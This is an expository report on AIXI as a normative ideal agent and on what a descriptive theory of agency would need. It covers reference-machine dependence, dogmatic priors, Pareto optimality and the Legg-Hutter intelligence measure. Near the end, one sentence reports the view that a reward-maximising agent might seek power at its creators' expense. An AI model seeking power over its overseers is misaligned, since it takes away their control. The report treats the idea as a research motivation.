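# AIXI as an ideal agent, and what a theory of which systems are agents would need

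## How an agent should act, and which things are agents

An agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal. People are the standard example, but economists apply the word to firms, biologists to animals and sometimes single cells, and computer scientists to robots and programs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal.

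People who study agents ask two different questions. The first is how an agent ought to act, given what it believes and wants. A theory that answers this question is *normative*. Decision theory, the general study of rational choice, is normative in this sense, and so is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The second question is which things in the world are agents, and what their goals and beliefs are. A theory that answers it is *descriptive*. A descriptive theory cannot assume in advance that the things it examines are agents, so it needs a neutral word for them. This report uses *system* for anything with identified inputs and outputs, whether or not it is an agent.

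A normative theory of how an agent should act need not answer the descriptive question of which things are agents. The theory assumes an agent whose goal someone has supplied, and works out what the agent should do. The descriptive question is whether a given cell, machine or program has a goal at all. Comparing it with the ideal agent does not settle this. No computer can run AIXI, so a strict comparison rules out people as well as stones. A looser comparison needs a rule for how far a system can fall short of the ideal and still count as an agent, and the definition of the ideal contains no such rule. Likewise, knowing that cats are agents does not tell an engineer how a robot should choose its actions.

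### Designing an agent and describing one

People who want to build an agent and people who want to recognise one also look for different theorems. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, drew this contrast in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (2019). A designer needs only one design that has the desirable properties, so it makes sense to ask for the strongest properties available, even if many other agents lack them. A describer needs a theorem showing that any system that meets certain conditions must have a certain form. Weak properties are enough here, provided that real systems have them.

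Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It was a major step for people designing agents, because a reasoner that uses it eventually reaches sensible beliefs about logic with only finite resources. It helps very little in describing existing agents, because bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors. Wentworth thinks the same is true of humans, though he calls that case more debatable.

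The difference in aim also changes which problems seem urgent. A designer worries about how an agent can reason about itself and hand its goals on to a successor, while a describer worries about how to spot agents in their surroundings, how to work out their goals, and whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Wentworth came to the subject wanting to describe organisms, neural networks and markets, and he suspected that this difference caused many of his disagreements with colleagues.

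Matt MacDermott used the words normative and descriptive for the same division in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023), and thought that the two bodies of work were drifting apart. He summed up the normative branch as a hunt for a version of AIXI that could exist inside the world it acts on. The descriptive branch, at its most ambitious, would start from a description with no agents in it, such as the weights of a neural network or a cellular model of a squirrel, and identify whatever goals and world-model the thing has. MacDermott suggested five problems for it:

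- Inputs and outputs. A physical description contains no actions or observations, so the modeller has to define them.
- Internal components. Agents presumably contain goals and a model of the world. What else do they contain, and how do the parts work mathematically?
- Future agents. How does an agent relate to its later self and its successors, and how far can goals pass down the line?
- Subagents and superagents. An agent may have agents as parts, and a group of agents may act as one. How do the goals at the two levels relate?
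- Identifying agents. Which parts of the world contain agents, and should we expect the answer to be accurate, like a model in physics, or only a rough guide, like one in economics?

The last of these, identifying the agent, has no normative counterpart, because a designer has already specified the agent and doesn't need to identify it. MacDermott pairs each of the others with a problem that designers of ideal agents had already recognized.

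Some researchers think describing agents in general is a harder version of designing one. A reader of MacDermott's post pointed him to a paper arguing that predicting agents in general requires understanding all of them, whereas a designer has to understand only one. MacDermott was not convinced, and replied that building a perfect chess algorithm is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules.

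The comparison seems right, within limits. A perfect algorithm would show where a weak program goes wrong, but not that the program always brings its queen out too early. Perfect play may still help, since a person who knows what a good move looks like will notice sooner that a program is trying to win. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a page from a research group's wiki, proposes using the ideal in roughly this way, and suggests that it may be most natural to define agents by contrast with an idealised version. It also acknowledges that there will be no single ideal. One could take the best agent that any computer could run, the best that can decide within a reasonable time, or the best that has only a simplified model of the world. An animal might come close to one of these standards but fall far short of another.

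### Histories, policies and priors

Both kinds of theory use the same few mathematical terms. The definitions below are close to those in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). The example is a heater controller that, at each time step, switches the heater on or off and then receives a reading of cold or warm.

A *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. After three steps, the controller's history might be (off, cold), (on, cold), (on, warm).

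A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. "Start with the heater off, then switch it on after a cold reading and off after a warm one" is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1. "Ignore the thermometer and toss a coin" is also a policy. Unlike a history, which records only what the system did, a policy also specifies what it would have done after other readings.

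An *environment* is the corresponding rule for the system's surroundings. It gives the probability of each observation, given the history and the latest action. In one simple environment, the next reading is warm with probability 0.8 if the heater is on and 0.3 if it is off.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each history or outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Orseau and colleagues assign a number between 0 and 1 at every step and add these up. A *reward* is such a number delivered at one step. If a warm reading is worth 1 and a cold reading 0, the history above has a total utility of 1.

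These terms make the two questions exact. For the normative question, we are given the environment and the utility function, and we calculate what the agent should do. Looking one step ahead, switching the heater on has an expected utility of 0.8 and leaving it off has 0.3, so the controller should switch it on. For the descriptive question, an observer knows the controller's policy, or perhaps only part of its history, but is given no utility function. The observer has to work out whether to describe the controller as preferring warmth.

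The remaining terms concern how much weight a reasoner should give to rival hypotheses before seeing any evidence. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. A *universal Turing machine* can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape. A laptop does something similar when it runs an emulator, which describes an old games console so that the laptop can behave like one.

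*Program length* is the number of bits in a program written for a chosen universal machine, called the *reference machine*. The length of the shortest program that prints a text measures how simple the text is. A short program with a loop can print a million zeros. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter one.

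The *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, turns these lengths into probabilities. It gives each computable hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of its shortest program. A hypothesis with a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The reasoner predicts with the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

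With this choice, if the true hypothesis takes $\ell$ bits, the mixture gives any sequence of data at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, not knowing the truth at the start therefore adds at most $\ell$ bits to the reasoner's total loss (10 bits for the 10-bit hypothesis), however long the data run.

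### The intentional stance

The best-known philosophical answer to the descriptive question is Daniel Dennett's. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent. One works out what beliefs and then what desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to further its desires. This strategy works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and on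 a chess computer, which won't take your knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

One worry is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the strategy gave us no new predictive power. A *trivial attribution* is a goal or belief that fits a system's behaviour but explains nothing about it. Stating in general terms what makes an attribution trivial is much harder than recognising one in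 a lectern.

### Six test cases

Definitions of agency are easier to compare when applied to particular systems. Six systems are enough for most purposes: a falling stone, a rock that happens to fit and block a pipe, a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards food, a trained game-playing network with fixed weights, and a person.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give a widely used definition of an agent. As Abel and colleagues set it out, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers its experience according to them. Few people would object to these conditions, but people disagree about whether a particular device originates its actions or merely responds to something outside it, and whether a goal belongs to the device or to its owner.

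People don't consider a falling stone an agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that saying the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly. A theory that counted the stone as an agent would fail to draw the distinction people wanted between agents and other systems.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock in a pipe that happens to be exactly the right size to stop the water. Intuitively, the rock is no more an agent than the falling stone, but it is a harder case because a plumber trying to stop the water could hardly do better. The quality of the outcome therefore cannot be what makes something an agent.

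*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a doorstop, which does its job merely by existing. It seems odd to say that a doorstop has a model of anything. The paper places a detective at the opposite extreme, searching for clues, speaking to witnesses and ruling out suspects. The doorstop differs from the rock in that somebody put it there for a purpose. Anyone who thinks a thing can get its goals from its maker might treat the two differently.

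People disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) list authors on both sides in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Russell and Norvig, in their artificial intelligence textbook, count even simple feedback devices as agents, and so do Wooldridge and Jennings. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent without being one.

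Several recent papers lean towards the sceptics. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to the intuition that a thermostat merely reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent "in the stronger sense", since it does little more than keep a set point and compare the temperature with it.

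Part of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Russell and Norvig have a separate category of goal-based agents, which use a model of their surroundings to check whether an action would achieve some aim, as when a robot taxi compares routes through a city. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), which summarises their scheme, presents such agents as more sophisticated than a thermostat. So the two camps can agree on what a thermostat lacks and still disagree on whether to call it an agent. The remaining dispute is over whether "keep the room at 20 degrees" is a goal of the thermostat or only of the person who set the dial. McGregor and colleagues think the thermostat deserves study even if the sceptics are right, because a theory should explain in what sense the thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

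Intuitively, a bacterium seems more like an agent than a thermostat does. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living organisms as agents, including bacteria, though it says this is less controversial for more highly organised organisms. But the way a bacterium finds food is not obviously more sophisticated than how a thermostat works. A species such as *E. coli* alternates straight swims with random turns, and turns less often while the concentration of food is rising. This takes a few seconds of memory and a simple comparison. So feedback alone can't justify calling the bacterium an agent and the thermostat a mere device. One possible difference is that the bacterium keeps itself alive by feeding, while a thermostat gains nothing from a warm room. Some definitions equate agency with self-maintenance. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* instead groups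 the cell with the thermostat, as things that are "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense.

The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a game-playing network with fixed weights, meaning that the numbers set by training no longer change. Given a board position, it returns a probability for each move. Orseau and colleagues note that it plays at a high level even without the full program's search through future positions. An opponent may naturally say that the network wants to win. An engineer can reply that it is a fixed function from positions to moves, as reactive as the thermostat but much longer to write down. People also disagree about whether the goal of winning belongs to the network or to the training process that produced it. McGregor and colleagues observe that people now have the same sort of dispute about large language models.

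People are the one case that a theory must count as agents. Kenton and colleagues suggest that humans may be the most prototypical agents, but that the same human can be almost perfectly agentic in one context and "manipulable like tools" in another. Dennett thought there may also be no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs and desires people have when they deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs.

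People can also behave like inanimate objects when they are constrained. A man tied to a chair for an hour will do roughly what the chair does. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* uses constraints of this sort to argue that observed behaviour is not enough to determine agency, since outside factors can keep a system from acting as it otherwise would. A history of that hour might not distinguish the man from the chair, but their policies would, because a policy also covers what each would do once the rope was untied.

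## How AIXI defines an ideal agent, and what it leaves to choice

AIXI combines two older ideas, decision theory and Solomonoff's universal prior. In decision theory, an agent that knows the probability of every outcome should take the action with the highest expected reward. The universal prior gives probabilities to an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings except that a computer could simulate them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows the true probabilities and can therefore calculate the right action, then replaces those probabilities with the universal prior.

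### The equation

Write $a_i$, $o_i$ and $r_i$ for the action, observation and reward at step $i$. At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1}r_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum runs over programs $q$ for the reference machine $U$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. Each program is a candidate for the agent's environment, taking in actions and printing observations and rewards. The sum includes only the programs that print exactly the sequence in question, each with a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The first $k-1$ observations and rewards have already happened, so a program that got any of them wrong drops out, and AIXI needs no other learning rule. To turn the weights into probabilities,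 one would divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, but this total is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The programs are deterministic, but a large family of them can represent a random environment, each with a different sequence of random outcomes written into it.

The term in brackets is the total reward from now until step $m$, the *horizon*, after which rewards don't count. Past rewards don't appear because no action can change them.

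The alternating maximums and sums represent the agent's planning. A sum averages over what the environment might do next, and a maximum picks the agent's best reply. Their order determines what the agent knows when it chooses each action. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent at step 1, and at step 2 gives it a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up. The maximum over the second action comes after the sum over the first observation, so the agent chooses its answer separately for each side it might see, and its expected reward is 1. If both maximums came first, the agent would have to choose its answer before seeing the coin, and its expected reward would be only 0.5.

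Hutter uses a series of chess games to show why the agent must look more than one step ahead. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. If it maximised only its next reward, it would play very badly, because almost no single move brings a reward.

Nobody can carry out this calculation, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon and no algorithm can determine in general what an arbitrary program will eventually print. Hutter constructed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which in a certain formal sense outperforms every other agent limited to computation time $t$ and program length $l$. Its running time is of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, and for programs of 100 bits the second factor is about $10^{30}$.

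### What AIXI is optimal for

By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior. This doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in its actual environment, and Hutter showed that no agent can do well in every environment. His example has two possible worlds. In one, taking action 1 first leads to heaven (a reward of 1 at every later step) and taking action 0 first leads to hell (a reward of 0 at every later step). In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must still pick a first action, and either choice leads to hell in one of the worlds.

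So Hutter looked for weaker guarantees. He proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also expected, but did not prove, that no other program could learn significantly faster across all problems, and that AIXI's proportion of wrong decisions would shrink towards zero in every environment "of relevance".

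### What the user has to supply

Hutter calls AIXI "parameter-free" and "a universal theory without adjustable parameters". This is fair in comparison with ordinary learning algorithms, since AIXI has no learning rate to tune and assumes only that the environment's probabilities are computable. But somebody has to specify three things before the equation determines an action: the reference machine $U$, the rewards and the horizon $m$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* introduces the same three as assumptions: some measure of a program's complexity, an input that divides into reward and percept, and a lifetime. Somebody also has to list the possible actions and observations, and to treat the agent as separate from the world that the programs describe, which also matters when we ask where an agent's boundary lies.

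AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of its input. Hutter chose this because people will be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate what is good and bad. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter add that building a goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and that explaining a goal in words works for people but not very well even for a dog or a cat. A reward signal requires no language, and whoever sends it can change the task without rebuilding the agent.

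The horizon worried Hutter more, and he called it the only "significant arbitrariness" in the model. One option is to fix the agent's lifetime, but people often don't know in advance how long they will run a system. Another is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Someone still has to choose the discount factor, which determines how far ahead the agent looks. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

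We also can't simply let the horizon go to infinity. In Hutter's example, an agent can take $l$ days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, with a reward of 1 for each day off and 0 for each day at work. If it has 12 days to live, it should work for 3 and rest for 9. If it lives for ever, working a little longer first always earns a longer holiday, so even an agent that knows the environment perfectly never stops working, and its total reward is zero. Hutter considered letting the horizon grow with the agent's age, as a person of 40 might plan for the next 40 years, but he preferred to discount step $k$ by $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $k$. That length depends on the reference machine too.

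Hutter wrote that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the choice of universal Turing machine. His confidence came from a theorem that holds for prediction.

### The invariance theorem

Different machines need programs of different lengths for the same job. A definition that goes back to Solomonoff, which *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) sets out, keeps the difference within limits. A machine $U$ is universal if, for every machine $V$, there is a fixed string $v$ such that $U$ does with $v$ followed by $x$ whatever $V$ does with $x$ alone. The string $v$ is an emulator for $V$. To print any text on $U$, one can therefore take the shortest program for $V$ and put the emulator in front:

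$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+\ell(v)$$

Here $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ on $U$. The length of the emulator doesn't depend on $x$. If both machines are universal, the same argument works in the other direction, so the lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines differ by at most a constant. This is the *invariance theorem*. With a 500-bit emulator each way, the lengths never differ by more than 500 bits, however long $x$ is.

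The probabilities that two universal machines give to any string of data also stay within constant factors of each other, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026). Specialists in algorithmic information theory have therefore mostly regarded the choice of machine as unimportant, and they prove theorems that hold for all universal machines.

This works for prediction. When the true sequence is deterministic and computable, Hutter's bound limits the universal predictor to about $1.4K$ errors in total, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. Switching to a universal machine on which that program is 500 bits longer raises the bound by about 700 errors over the entire infinite sequence. The predictor receives the next symbol whether or not its prediction was right, so every symbol tests every hypothesis, and the effect of a bad starting weight eventually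 disappears.

The predictions may take a long time to become accurate. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the error bound for any particular sequence is finite but can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a machine on which that sequence needs a very long program. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for someone who has to predict only the first hundred symbols.

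An agent that acts loses even the long-run guarantee, because what it observes depends on what it does. Hutter illustrates part of the problem with a task in which one answer out of $N$ gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The agent has to try answers one at a time, so in the worst case it fails $N-1$ times. If the answer takes 20 bits to specify, that is about a million failures, whereas a predictor facing a 20-bit sequence would make at most about 28 errors. This agent does eventually find the answer. The problem is worse when an error can't be undone, or when the agent never tries the better action.

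### A button that cannot be unpressed

Suppose an agent's experience has ruled out all but two worlds, A and B. In both, waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step and reveals nothing about which world the agent is in. The agent can also press a button, which permanently changes the reward to 1 per step in world A and 0 in world B.

If the shortest programs for A and B are 10 and 12 bits long, their weights are in the ratio $2^{-10}:2^{-12}$, or 4 to 1, so A has a probability of 0.8. Pressing is worth 0.8 a step and waiting 0.5, so the agent presses.

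Now take a second reference machine, on which A needs 12 bits and B needs 10. A has a probability of 0.2, so pressing has an expected reward of 0.2 a step, and the agent waits. Waiting gives it no evidence about which world it is in, so the probabilities stay the same and it waits again. It will wait forever, even if it is in world A, where pressing would give twice the reward.

The invariance theorem allows this, since two bits is tiny compared with the differences it permits. A predictor in the second agent's position would soon recover. If it saw a reading 20 times as likely in A as in B, its odds in favour of A would go from 1:4 to 5:1. The agent never gets such a reading because it has decided against the only action that would produce one.

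The first agent may also be wrong. If it is, it finds out one step after pressing, when it can do nothing about it, while the second agent never finds out.

The two machines lead to different actions largely because pressing the button is irreversible. If the button could be released, the second agent could press it once as an experiment and then do whatever turned out to be better. With $n$ steps left, it would expect $0.2n+0.8\times 0.5(n-1)$, or $0.6n-0.4$, from this plan and $0.5n$ from waiting throughout. The experiment therefore has the higher expected reward whenever more than four steps remain, and after it both machines lead to the same action.

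### The dogmatic prior

Pressing the button in the example really is irreversible, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that believing in such a danger can be enough to control what the agent does. They scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0. For any computable policy, such as "always wait", and any small positive number $\varepsilon$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above $\varepsilon$. They call such a prior *dogmatic* because fear of hell, meaning the worst possible future, makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

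The proof starts from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of all the computable environments. Leike and Hutter then define a punishing world $\nu$. It behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the chosen policy, and pays 0 for ever after the first departure from it. They mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight through $\xi$. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so its experience cannot shift weight between them. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the punishing world $\nu$ keeps a probability of about 0.91 and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ about 0.09. Departing from the policy yields no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. Obeying is worth more than 0.1 by assumption, so AIXI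 obeys and cannot learn that the threat is empty.

The dogmatic prior can come from a machine that isn't grotesquely inefficient. For $\varepsilon=1/1000$, the dogmatic machine needs only a 10-bit emulator to run programs written for the ordinary one. The emulator that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs has to contain a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is simple.

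AIXI can then fail at easy tasks. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, it can stay forever with any slot machine that pays something. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, compared with half for random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this last failure, because a threat about later steps doesn't affect its choices.

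Comparing systems with AIXI can rule some out as agents only if the reference machine is fixed first. If the horizon is finite, then for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones, along every history the policy can lead to. This holds even if the rewards stay fixed. So even a thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is already hot acts as AIXI would on some reference machine.

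Leike and Hutter also define an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite horizon $m$ and two possible actions. On their altered machine, every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the simulated world. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so both actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and it has to be built for a particular horizon.

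### Pareto optimality

None of this contradicts Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any universal prior. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all the computable ones, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

To see why, suppose a rival policy does at least as well as ours in every environment and better in some. The two must act differently after some history that both could reach. Say that after four steps the rival presses a button and our policy waits. We can construct an environment that reproduces those four steps and then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent waits at step 5, and 0 if it presses. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the supposition. Such an environment is always computable, even when our policy isn't, because its program only has to store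 one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and each policy has enough of them to do better than any given rival in at least one.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The other claim on AIXI's behalf was that it is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter had started from the informal definition that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure, in Leike and Hutter's notation, is

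$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

The sum runs over the computable environments $\nu$. $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the environment's weight, about $2^{-K(\nu)}$. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says the environments are weighted "so that simpler environments count more". AIXI gets the highest score by definition, since this score is what it maximises.

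Hutter described the measure as "objective" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), but its ranking of policies can depend on the choice of machine. In the button example, if A and B were the only two environments, pressing at once would score 0.8 on the first machine and 0.2 on the second, while waiting would score 0.5 on both.

Leike and Hutter proved that changing the universal prior can change the full measure almost as much as possible. For the AIXI defined by one machine, they construct an environment in which its first action leads to minimum reward forever ("hell") and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever ("heaven"). They then give this environment a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ in a new universal prior. Under the new prior, the old AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, and any policy that takes a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

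They also kept the measure fixed and changed the agent. A computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, because it only has to reproduce a very bad policy's actions until discounting makes later rewards negligible. An AIXI with a prior dogmatic about that computable policy will then score almost as badly. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is also a prior under which its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

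Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory" because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Hutter was also an author of the original claim that their paper undermined, so there is little dispute about the mathematics, though people can still disagree about how much the result matters.

### Natural machines and more exploration

Excluding such machines as contrived requires a criterion for which reference machines are sensible, and that is hard to state. A sensible machine presumably would not give short programs to complicated environments that trap the agent at minimal reward, as the machine behind a dogmatic prior does. Markus Müller tried to derive a criterion by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with short emulators likelier than long ones, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. One could instead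 require the machine to have short emulators to and from some standard machine, but then one has to choose the standard.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* offers what it calls a partial answer. If some class of universal machines has properties that are desirable for induction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights over machines or mixtures. This condition leaves open which machines qualify. *Realism about the external world* instead counts as a theory's predictions only what holds on every universal machine. That is a good rule for a theory of prediction, but it gives AIXI with a finite horizon almost no advice about how to act, since any deterministic policy is the best one on some machine.

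The other reply is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter trace the whole problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies on its prior, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct the prior. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, but it may never learn what rewards it would have got by behaving otherwise.

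*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually pick world A and press the button, whatever the reference machine. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, another agent with added exploration, has a proven guarantee called *weak asymptotic optimality*. This means that in every computable environment, the gap between the reward the agent can expect and the most it could expect from its current position goes to zero on average over time. Laurent Orseau had shown that AIXI doesn't achieve this. No agent can meet the stronger requirement that the gap itself go to zero in all computable environments.

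The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent only with the best it could do "from its current position". In world A, an agent that waits for ever falls short by 0.5 at every step, so the criterion requires it to press at some point. It can't tell A from B beforehand, so it has to press in B as well. It then gets zero reward for ever in B, but zero is now the best it can get, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter object that an agent can satisfy the criterion by walking into a trap, and that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They leave open what the right criterion is.

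A stronger result is that a Bayesian agent converges to optimal behaviour if it considers only environments in which it can always get back to where it was, and if it looks further and further ahead as time passes. But the first condition means the agent assumes it can recover from any mistake, which few real agents could safely do.

Researchers who developed the theory still use AIXI as a standard. The publisher's abstract of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, treats universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Leike and Hutter had earlier allowed that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard. A designer can work with a relative standard by fixing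 a machine that seems reasonable and asking how close a practical program comes to the AIXI of that machine. Such a standard is less helpful for deciding whether a bacterium is an agent, because neither the bacterium nor the theory determines which machine to use.

### AIXI with other utilities

The reward is the easiest of the three choices to generalise. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ over whole histories, so the environment need not send a reward. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected value of $u$ under the universal prior. Others had proposed particular cases, such as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprise and explore for its own sake. Wyeth and Hutter were motivated partly by safety. They think an agent built to maximise a reward signal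 would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so people may want to specify the utility directly.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent receives a single reward of $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it first presses a button, and values a reward equally whenever it arrives. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 11 gives slightly more. The agent should press eventually, but whenever it presses, waiting one more step would have been better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be *continuous*, which means roughly that the difference events can make to utility shrinks toward zero the later they happen.

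Generalising the utility function revealed another choice. Some programs in the universal mixture eventually stop printing, and no algorithm can filter them out in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, or as the agent's ignorance of what comes next, because the hypothesis makes no further prediction. For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter explore a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

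How a program's silence is read can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance at each use of ending the sequence before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses action 1. If silence means ignorance, the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, because the example allows no reward below 1. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent chooses it. When 0 is among the possible rewards and none are negative, the two readings agree on the value of the ordinary reward sum. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's silence tends to coincide with a chance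 of death.

### Why the score is no test of agency

A descriptive theory could not identify agents by fixing a reasonable machine, calculating each system's Legg-Hutter intelligence, and calling the high scorers agents. Even an exact score would measure success at goals that somebody else has set, not whether the system is an agent. The measure is also incomputable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that it is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

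Leike and Hutter call the ideal reward-minimizing agent AIXI's "twin sister". Minimizing reward is exactly as hard as maximizing it, since subtracting every reward from 1 turns one problem into the other. The twin plans as far ahead and learns as well as AIXI, but it gets the lowest score, below a policy of choosing actions at random, which scores 1/2 if the prior treats high and low rewards alike. A knowledge-seeking agent would also score lower whenever the surprising course of action was not the rewarding one, although it would clearly be pursuing something.

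The same goes for real systems. AlphaGo's policy network has fixed weights and no input for rewards, so it could not learn a new task from a reward signal. It would probably do poorly in most environments, however well it plays Go. A person would do well only if they cared about the reward. Someone who ignored it and spent the whole test writing a novel could get a very low score.

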